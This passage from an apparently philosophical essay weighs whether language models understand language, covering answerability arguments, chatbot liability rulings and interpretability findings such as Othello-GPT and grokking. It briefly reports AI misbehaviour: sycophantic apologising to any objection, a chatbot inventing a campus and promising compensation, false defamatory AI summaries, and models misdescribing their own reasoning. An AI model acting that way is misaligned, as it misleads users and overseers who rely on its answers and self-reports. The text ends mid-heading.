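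Yet people can understand a sentence without caring whether it is true. Almotahari mentions bullshitters, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speakers indifferent to the truth. A salesman who says that a car has had one careful owner, without knowing or caring whether it has, still understands what he is telling the customer. Haugeland's defender can answer that the salesman cares about being right on other matters, such as whether the customer's cheque will clear. That is a fair reply, but it means that indifference in particular conversations proves little about understanding. To deny on these grounds that a model understands, one would have to show that nothing in it does what concern does in people, which is to make them notice and resolve conflicts between claims.

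### The argument against models

These ideas combine into an argument that models cannot understand language:

1. Understanding language requires being answerable for what one says.
2. Being answerable requires having something at stake, or being a lasting self that others can hold to its word.
3. Language models have nothing at stake and are not lasting selves of this kind.
4. Therefore language models do not understand language.

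Fenoglio ties understanding closely to answerability. Fenoglio calls conversation between people and models "asymmetric communication" because the human bears all the responsibility. Only the human judges whether an output is correct, only humans bear the consequences of relying on it, and an output that no human takes up has no standing. Greater ability would not change this, and neither would success in reporting internal states, because a report is a commitment only if others can challenge it and sanction whoever made it. Being answerable is a position in a social practice, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position.

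Requiring responsibility makes understanding more like a licence to practise medicine than like knowledge of medicine. When a medical board withdraws a doctor's licence, she still knows as much medicine as before. Likewise, if new institutions made models answerable for their statements without changing the models themselves, it would be strange to say that the models had begun to understand English. Fenoglio disagrees, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument that nothing about an isolated system determines what counts as its using a word correctly. Even if Wittgenstein is right, his argument shows only that some community must maintain the standards. English speakers maintain them for the word "train", and a model can meet or fail those standards whether or not anyone holds it responsible.

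In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that models cannot own what they say. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure is not usually to blame, because the movement doesn't express any commitment. Someone who means to keep a promise recognises it as her own and can tell whether she has kept it. On Keshet's account, a model does neither, and its answers vary because tokens are sampled at random, not because it makes a choice. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

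Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make anyone an author, but it doesn't prevent authorship either. Developers can have the software always take the most probable token. The model would then give the same answer whenever it got the same prompt, but nobody would think this changed how committed it was to its answers. Whether it has anything like a commitment depends on the computation before the sampling. Keshet's case about that computation relies mainly on the training objective and on the arguments of Searle and Harnad, none of which settles what a trained model does. Keshet's conclusion is also about moral responsibility, so it counts against understanding only if understanding requires answerability.

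### People who understand and answer for nothing

A woman reads a detective novel and never mentions it to anyone. She asserts nothing, so she has nothing to answer for, yet she follows the plot. She would understand the book just as well if she were alone on an island with no prospect of rescue, so her understanding doesn't depend on the possibility that she might discuss the book and have to defend her reading of it. Even there, if she suspected the butler and the last chapter proved her wrong, she would change her mind. Her understanding plausibly requires this sensitivity to error, which she has without being accountable to anybody.

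Brandom's defender could say that she was accountable in the past, because she learned English from people who corrected her. Accountability then becomes a condition on how understanding is acquired. But people also judged models' answers, and training changed the models accordingly. The defender would have to explain why that doesn't count as accountability.

Young children are a different case because they do talk. If a two-year-old says there is a dog in the garden and there isn't, nobody accuses her of negligence. As Almotahari puts it, adults manage such speakers and don't blame them. But a child who runs to the window when someone else says there is a dog in the garden has understood the sentence. Her case does give Brandom some support, because adults often treat children as more responsible than they are. They say, "But you told me you'd finished," which may help the child learn what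 her words commit her to. Being held responsible may therefore deepen a child's understanding, though she understands something before adults start treating her this way.

A court interpreter can say "I never saw the car" without claiming anything about what she herself saw. If the sentence is false, the witness has lied, not the interpreter. Yet the interpreter has to understand the testimony better than most people in the room. The example shows that a person can understand a claim without being committed to its truth. It doesn't show that understanding can exist without any responsibility, because the interpreter is still responsible for the accuracy of the translation.

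The conditions for being answerable also look less relevant to understanding when we apply them to people. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, doubt that chatbots make assertions, partly because chatbots have no interests and losing credibility is not bad for them. They may be right about assertion, but a dying woman who no longer cares whether anyone thinks her reliable still understands her visitors. A man with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes. It is useless to hold him to what he said yesterday, but he can understand the question he is answering now.

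### A model that corrects itself

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user objects, and the model apologises and names Canberra. Leighton uses this case to distinguish norm-sensitivity, the ability to adjust to norms, from norm-responsibility, which requires recognising oneself as bound by them. On this view, the model has only norm-sensitivity. It may make the same mistake in a new conversation, and Leighton takes this to show that it never revised anything. Stored memories don't help, because a model can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as its own. To do that, it would have to let the statement constrain what it says next, and defend, revise or retract the statement when it conflicts with something the model says later.

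The example of amnesia suggests that a fresh conversation is a poor test of whether the model understood the correction. It is better to test why the model changed its answer. Raters tend to reward apologies, so a model may give way to any objection, and a user can check for this by objecting to a correct answer. If the model gives Canberra as Australia's capital and the user insists on Sydney, a model that merely placates people will apologise again, while one that responds to reasons will keep its answer until it gets some evidence against it. When the model has made a mistake, it should also withdraw whatever it inferred from it, such as advice to fly to Sydney to see the national parliament. Its behaviour is better evidence here than its own explanation, since models often describe inaccurately how they reached an answer.

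Leighton also observes that a model may reason to opposite conclusions about the same dilemma when someone changes the framing. People do this as well, but they usually feel some pressure to explain themselves once someone points out the conflict. If a model reliably resolved such conflicts when users pointed them out, it would be keeping track of which claims had adequate support. That is a large part of what Brandom requires for grasping a concept, but a model might do it without owing the user anything.

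### Respect for the other speaker

Almotahari argues from the way people treat one another in conversation. If a passer-by asks a lost stranger at a station whether they need help, then interrupts the answer to say that he was only curious, he has behaved badly and shown that he is a poor communicator. A user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering has done nothing wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

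1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect, which is a disposition to take the hearer's goal in the conversation into account and act accordingly.
2. If one party to a cooperative conversation has this respect, fairness requires the other to return it.
3. Nobody has to show such respect to a present-day language model.
4. So models don't have discursive respect and are not cooperative speakers.
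5. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.
6. So models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari extends this to understanding with an example from chess. Someone who can sort final positions into wins and losses, but doesn't know that players try to win, lacks the concept of winning. Similarly, Almotahari argues, to understand truth one must know how to aim at it when telling people things. This takes discursive respect, so models don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. Almotahari asks how they could then know what the sentence means, and presents this as a challenge that enthusiasts must meet, but doesn't claim that they can't meet it.

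Being unable to do something need not show a lack of knowledge, since a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata. Almotahari replies that the violinist only needs an impediment removed, whereas a model would have to become vulnerable in a way that made disrespect a harm to it.

This answer exposes a weakness in the argument from reciprocity. If people owe models no respect because disrespect can't harm them, that explains why closing the tab is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model takes the user's goal into account. Almotahari's definition of discursive respect mentions only the disposition to take that goal into account, not vulnerability. In Kwon's experiments, for example, models encoded whether a user wanted recognition or criticism, though some often ignored it.

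Children pose a problem for extending the argument to understanding. Almotahari accepts that very young children are not cooperative speakers and don't make assertions in this strict sense, and also counts normal growth among the ways of losing an impediment. But a child who learns to consider what other people want to know seems to gain an ability rather than lose an impediment. If so, the argument may imply that she didn't know what "The dog is in the garden" meant until she learned to do this.

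### Who answers for a chatbot

If a chatbot cannot answer for its statements, perhaps nobody can. Löhr takes the idea of a responsibility gap from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. The lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned, so it is hard to say who is responsible.

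Löhr thinks that chatbots create gaps in responsibility for what is said. For example, a home assistant that has kept adapting to its owner for a year after the sale agrees to turn on the oven at six, but doesn't do it. The manufacturer's technicians find no defect, since the device is still learning. The manufacturer doesn't seem to owe an apology for this lapse, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of owing one. Löhr argues that people must either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or deny that chatbots assert and promise things, which would leave no words for what chatbots do. Löhr prefers the first option.

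Denying that chatbots assert things has fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. Almotahari suggests that chatbots may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks or some animal signals do. Users can also still say that a chatbot has produced a false sentence, which is often all they need to say.

Others hold that a chatbot speaks as a proxy. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or assertion, and that responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel proposed in 2022 that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If Amazon's assistant orders chocolate but socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr denies that Amazon is responsible for everything the assistant says, such as a mistaken report that the sun is shining.

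*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a ruling on a chatbot's false statement by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's real policy, given on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

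Air Canada owed a duty of care to Moffatt specifically, so a company can stand in the directed relation that Löhr thinks the proxy view fails to supply. The tribunal also found that the airline had negligently made a false representation, although the chatbot produced the words. But the tribunal said it didn't matter whether information came from a chatbot or a static page, so the ruling doesn't show that a chatbot can perform speech acts on a company's behalf. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada gave no information about what kind of program it was.

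Two German courts reached similar results in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in Hamm, where a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website had falsely called its doctors specialists. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. In Munich, a court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that accompany search results. One summary had accused a publisher of running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they contained claims found in none of the pages they cited. According to PPC Land, the court also reasoned that victims of such statements would otherwise have no legal remedy. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

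A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. City News Service reports that when Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and recommended a lawsuit. It admitted the mistake only when Liang produced official admissions documents. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system cannot make legally binding expressions of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither party appealed.

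This looks like the gap Löhr describes, because the chatbot produced the words of a promise and nobody had to keep it. But a forged signature on a contract doesn't bind the person named, and nobody concludes from this that a promise can exist without a promiser. One can say the same about the chatbot's offer. False information is different, because it can do harm even if nobody has asserted it, and courts can hold a company responsible for what it publishes.

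### Responsibility without understanding

The Munich ruling holds Google responsible for summaries that none of its employees wrote. Vetrugno says that a company's board can be accountable for an AI system without understanding all of its outputs. The court interpreter, by contrast, understands the testimony but isn't responsible for its truth. A decision about who is responsible for a chatbot's statement is therefore poor evidence about whether the chatbot understands it.

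Responsibility is more plausibly a condition on asserting than on understanding. If a woman told a friend when the last train left, but denied that he could ever hold her responsible for what she said, one might doubt that she had really told him anything. Language models plausibly don't make assertions in this full sense, even when they produce true sentences about trains for good reasons. Someone who relies on such a sentence can check the timetable or complain to the company, but can't hold the model responsible for what it said.

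Brandom's account of concepts is still useful if we drop the requirement that whoever grasps a concept must be answerable for what they say. A chess arbiter knows which moves the rules allow and what follows from them, but isn't playing. Similarly, a system might know that the claim "the last train is at nine" rules out a train at ten, and that a current timetable supports the claim while an old one doesn't, without vouching for anything itself. Brandom's defender may reply that the arbiter is answerable too, because players can appeal against the arbiter's decisions. But an arbiter who watched at home and silently reached the same decisions would know the rules just as well.

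## What has been found inside trained models

A chess arbiter who always rules correctly may be applying the rules, or may have memorised a huge list of positions and their rulings. Someone who watched a few hundred games might not be able to tell which. The difference matters if understanding is a grasp of connections, because nothing in the list connects one ruling with another. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz adopt this view of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and several recent philosophers say that people understand a subject when they grasp how its parts are related.

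Test scores are a poor guide to whether a model has grasped such connections. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses stories that test whether a reader can track a character's false belief. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did about as well on them as nine-year-old children, but small changes to the stories made its answers much worse. Chen and colleagues add that even people who equate understanding with ability have a reason to look inside a system, because knowing the mechanism helps show how far an ability extends.

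Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained model computes its output. Researchers can record every number in a network as it processes a sentence, change some of them and run the same sentence again, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Three tests for a representation

Engineers often call any internal state that correlates with something a representation of it. Philosophers usually ask for more. Millière and Buckner describe conditions that amount to three tests:

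1. **Information.** The state varies reliably with the thing it is supposed to represent.
2. **Use.** The system relies on the state, so changing it changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent.
3. **Error.** The state can be wrong, and when it is, the system makes the corresponding mistake.

The third test is the hardest to apply. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. The frog has made a mistake when it responds to a bee only if the state's function is to track flies, rather than both flies and bees. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding explains how training could give a model's states such functions.

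In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT handles the difference between singular and plural. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", for example, the verb has to agree with "boy", although "keys" is closer. The researchers hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go".

To test for information, they trained a linear probe, which takes the vector r for a word at some layer and estimates the probability that the word is singular:

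P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here θ is a direction the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural at every layer of BERT.

This shows that the information is there, but not that BERT uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Complicated probes raise a further worry. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so a powerful probe might itself compute from those activations almost anything that could be worked out from the sentence. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

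To test for use, Lasri and colleagues removed the information by deleting the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction:

r′ = r − (θ · r / |θ|²) θ

Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover grammatical number from BERT's vectors, then deleted the direction the probe had used. In two dimensions, if that direction is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left until no linear probe could recover the number. BERT then became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been relying on the information. They also found that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and for verbs. The information passes from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

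The error test starts with a mistake, such as a model predicting "go" after "The boy that holds the keys". If the model has misrepresented the subject's number, the probe should classify the relevant state as plural. Researchers can then shift that state towards singular, leaving everything else unchanged, and see whether the model predicts "goes". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar intervention on a model's encoding of number that made its agreement more accurate, as one would expect if misrepresenting number had caused some of the errors.

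Number is a property of words, however, so a model could represent it perfectly and have no states about boys or keys. Nor is representing something the same as understanding it, since a thermostat's metal strip arguably passes all three tests for temperature. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask what a model's representations connect, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different descriptions and appearances of a single thing.
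- State-of-the-world understanding connects things and properties into facts, and keeps track of the facts as they change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge feature

People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as the orange bridge in San Francisco, and in hundreds of languages. A model that has the concept should treat all of these as referring to one thing. Researchers can't usually find such a concept by looking at single neurons, because each neuron responds to many unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes some interference, but the interference is limited because few features are relevant to any particular text.

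Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the model's activations by adding together directions from a very large set. Training penalizes the use of many directions at once, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few for each activation. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any token, and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

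One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

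They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model usually said it had none, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up in May 2024, and it brought conversations on all sorts of subjects back to the bridge.

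The experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco.

A less famous feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which responds to errors in computer code, gives more convincing evidence. It was active when a programmer had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling occurred in English directions for a walk. It also responded to division by zero, so it wasn't just detecting typing errors. When the researchers turned it up while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message. When they turned it strongly down on faulty code, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. The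 feature comes close to passing the error test, because setting it to the wrong value caused the mistake one would predict from its supposed content.

The names of these features can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that the feature also activates weakly for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They argue that strong activations affect behaviour most and are highly specific. This is reasonable, but it means the label fits only part of what the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring how reliably the feature activates when a text is about the bridge.

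### Changing facts: the board inside Othello-GPT

Knowing that Madrid is in Spain takes more than having a concept of Madrid. According to Beckmann and Queloz, models store facts like this mainly in the layers that process each token separately, where weights link one feature to another. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, for example, these weights can activate an "in San Francisco" feature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of cities from the activations of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and that this worked however the prompt was worded. Such a probe could presumably be used to estimate Madrid's location, though decoding alone bears only on the information test.

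Facts that change are harder to track, and the best-known experiment on them uses the board game Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

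*Emergent World Representations* (Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers kept games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of one training set. The network still produced legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised.

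Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its internal board. Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on C4 and a white one on D4. Black may play E4, which traps the white disc. If someone changes the internal state for D4 from white to black, E4 no longer traps anything on that line. After edits like this, the network's predictions were legal for the altered board and not for the real one. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened through a window to people calling out their moves and has laid out the position in seeds. If someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a different move.

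Because the linear probes had failed, the complicated probes might have worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others largely removed this doubt by using linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, instead of black and white. The probes could then read every square almost perfectly. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both colours in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in these terms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes worked even on a network with a single layer.

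Later work supports this account and adds detail. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. It also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard, which extended the experiment to larger, newer models and found that they developed very similar internal boards.

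*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that Othello-GPT has an accurate but imperfect model of the board. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on this model and more on shortcuts. Millière and Buckner report evidence that it works out the board using a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent method. They also find no evidence that it tries out sequences of future moves, so it may use its model of the board only to choose the next move.

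Chen and colleagues found a more obviously defective internal map in a system trained on taxi routes. The system predicted routes well, but when they reconstructed the street map that its predictions implied, the map contained impossible streets. A driver using this map would be fine on familiar routes but might get lost as soon as a road was closed. A system can therefore predict well using something like a map without having a coherent model of the world.

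### Principles: from memorising to calculating

The clearest example of a network that learned a general method involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the modulus is 12, then 7 + 8 = 3, just as eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

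Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does the sums. It turns numbers into angles, and the method is easy to follow with a modulus of 12. Each step around the clock is then 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle:

- For 7, the cosine is −0.866 and the sine is −0.5.
- For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.866.

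It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry, where A and B are the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With these numbers, the cosine of the sum is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point on the circle with these coordinates is at 90 degrees, which is three steps of 30, so the answer is 3. An angle of 450 degrees is the same as one of 90, so the calculation doesn't need to subtract 12.

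The network doesn't read off the angle directly. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle C of that answer:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is highest, at 1, when the angles match. But the neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the neighbours would score more than 0.998. The network separates these close scores by doing the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the results. At frequency 5, for example, each step is five times as large, or 150 degrees, so a wrong answer that was close at frequency 1 can be far away.

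| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The real network mainly used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five, the network's answers were no better than guesses. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, its performance improved slightly. The network was therefore using the method they had described.

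The researchers also tracked the method as it developed. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually built up the general method while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. That accuracy rose sharply only in the last phase, when the network lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove this loss because it favours one compact method over thousands of separate answers. Networks trained without such a penalty did not show the late jump in accuracy, which is known as grokking.

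Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The network did more than store a table, and its method rests on facts about circles that explain why the answers are correct. But its understanding, if that is the right word, is very narrow. It has no symbol for the number 113, so it can't add with a modulus of 114, and it can't use its method for anything else. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such crystallised understanding, which training has fixed, from the fluid kind that would let a system find a new principle for a new problem.

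Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator trained to produce a picture of the answer. The generator also used repeating waves and the trigonometric identities. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by an algorithm that doesn't use these identities.

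### Whether a useful variable is about anything

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection to treating any of these internal states as concepts. A system that predicts data from a complicated source will usually have latent variables, internal quantities that summarise the data. These tend to match variables in the source because this makes prediction efficient, but it doesn't follow that they are about anything. A computer model of the climate, for instance, may produce jet streams without containing any variable for them. An expert could find the jet streams in its output, but nobody would say the program understands them.

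Beckmann and Queloz answer that the features do more than correlate with things. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board state changes its moves in a way that only makes sense if the edited state stands for the contents of a square. The success of linear probes also separates this case from the climate model, since it shows that the network stores the information in a simple form that its later layers can use directly. Their third argument is that the directions for neighbouring squares are arranged roughly like the board. They treat it as preliminary because Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of the pattern in randomly scrambled data.

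The answer works against anyone who thinks the states are mere by-products, but it has less force against someone who agrees that a state does all this and still denies that it is about the board. In Othello, the moves determine the position, so one could say the network's states are only about sequences of moves. However, a person who follows a game by hearing the moves is in the same situation, and it would be strange to deny that she is thinking about the board. The critic can reply that she has seen boards before. The two sides then disagree about whether aboutness depends on perception or on causal role, which more experiments on Othello-GPT won't settle.

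### From small networks to large ones

Othello, with its 64 squares and fixed rules, is much simpler than the world described in newspapers. A network with one layer and a single task may also have a neater internal structure than a model that has to handle many tasks. These differences are a serious objection to generalising from the board-game and addition experiments, but a weaker objection to generalising from the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was found in a commercial model.

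Work from 2025 partly answers it. Several studies found that ordinary language models also add using waves of different frequencies, though they combine this with rougher methods. Anthropic's researchers developed ways of tracing the steps by which a commercial model produces a particular answer, and found how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a limited line length. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line and the maximum length, and compares them by rotating one representation relative to the other. This method is strikingly similar to the addition network's, and nobody designed the model to use it.

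The difference between memorising and general methods also appears in larger models. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that matter for many inputs and those that matter for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model largely stopped reciting passages from its training data and became worse at answering factual questions from memory. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. The model had kept what it memorised alongside more general methods, whereas the small addition network had discarded what it memorised.

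These results show that large models contain mechanisms like the ones in small networks, but not how much of a model's performance depends on them. Someone who gets a good answer about Spanish politics can't tell from the answer whether a general method, a stored passage or some mixture produced it. Millière and Buckner also consider it controversial whether language models use internal structures that match those of the real world, as Othello-GPT uses one that matches its board.

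### Whether researchers find what they look for

Researchers choose what to train a probe to detect, but the probe may instead detect something that happens to correlate with it. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect some feature that true statements in the training set shared, such as being simple and positive. Without the test on negations, a researcher could easily have concluded that the probes detected the model's beliefs.

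Sparse autoencoders were meant to reduce this problem, since researchers don't specify in advance which concepts to find. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to doubt that they do. They built artificial data from features they had chosen, and three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random.

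| Measure | Trained autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well editing features changes the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If partly random features do this well, high scores on these measures are not good evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. This undermines the inference from millions of interpretable features to millions of concepts. It weakens the best individual cases less, since the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge still responded to the bridge in several languages and still changed what the model said. It is now less certain whether the model uses that direction as a single unit or the autoencoder extracted it from something more complicated.

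Researchers can also miss structure because they expect it to take a different form. This happened when they searched for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, and it happened with multiplication. Small networks can grok modular multiplication, but when researchers analysed them with the waves that had explained addition, they saw a confusing mixture of all frequencies and concluded that the networks used a different, less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had used the wrong kind of wave.

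The networks use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² (since 9 is 2 more than 7), and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁶, which is 1. This matches the ordinary product, 8, which is 1 more than 7. When researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the networks were again adding angles. So if a search inside a much larger model finds no clear pattern, the model may have no simple method, or nobody may have thought of the right way to arrange the numbers yet.

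## A different kind of understanding, or less of the same

The small networks that learned modular addition did it by adding angles, a method people don't learn at school. We could say that they understand addition differently from people, understand less of it, or only calculate. Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, and the answer affects what their users can rely on. A model that understands leases as a lawyer does, only less well, should make mistakes like a trainee's, while one that understands them in its own way may make mistakes unlike any person's.

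Mitchell and Krakauer made an early case for a difference in kind. On their account, human understanding develops by compression. Ptolemy described the motions of the planets with epicycles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motions by gravity. People seem to have an innate drive to find such compressed explanations. When a model relies on a correlation, as BERT relied on the word "not", researchers call it a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether the term would still make sense if such correlations gave a model all the abilities that concepts give people.

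Mitchell and Krakauer also mention AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Both make better predictions than people can, by what some observers call an alien form of intuition. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI research has created several new modes of understanding, which they compare to species suited to different environments. If so, statistical models should do better on problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and people should do better where knowledge is limited and the causes are strong. The proposal has some content because tests could show that these predictions are wrong.

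### Many mechanisms and little economy

Beckmann and Queloz find more detailed support in research on models' internal computations. A language model has room for many mechanisms, and little in its training limits how many it develops, so it tends to run several at once and combine their results. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways. "Plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, including football, while the name activates "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives.

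These mechanisms vary in quality. Some apply a general principle, others repeat passages from the training text, and many rely on superficial patterns. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members mostly work alone and differ widely in expertise. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to content sometimes override it. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, it follows that some apples are institutions. Models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

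People also tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, so this example does little to distinguish them from models. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts and parallel processes, but they think people, unlike models, can override a shortcut and try to explain more with fewer principles.

That difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because it compares typical language models with people at their most systematic. Someone may know by heart which of her recipes need a hot oven and never look for the underlying principle. It took a community of astronomers some fifteen centuries to get from Ptolemy to Newton. Training can also favour economical solutions. In the small addition networks, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

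### How a model adds 36 and 59

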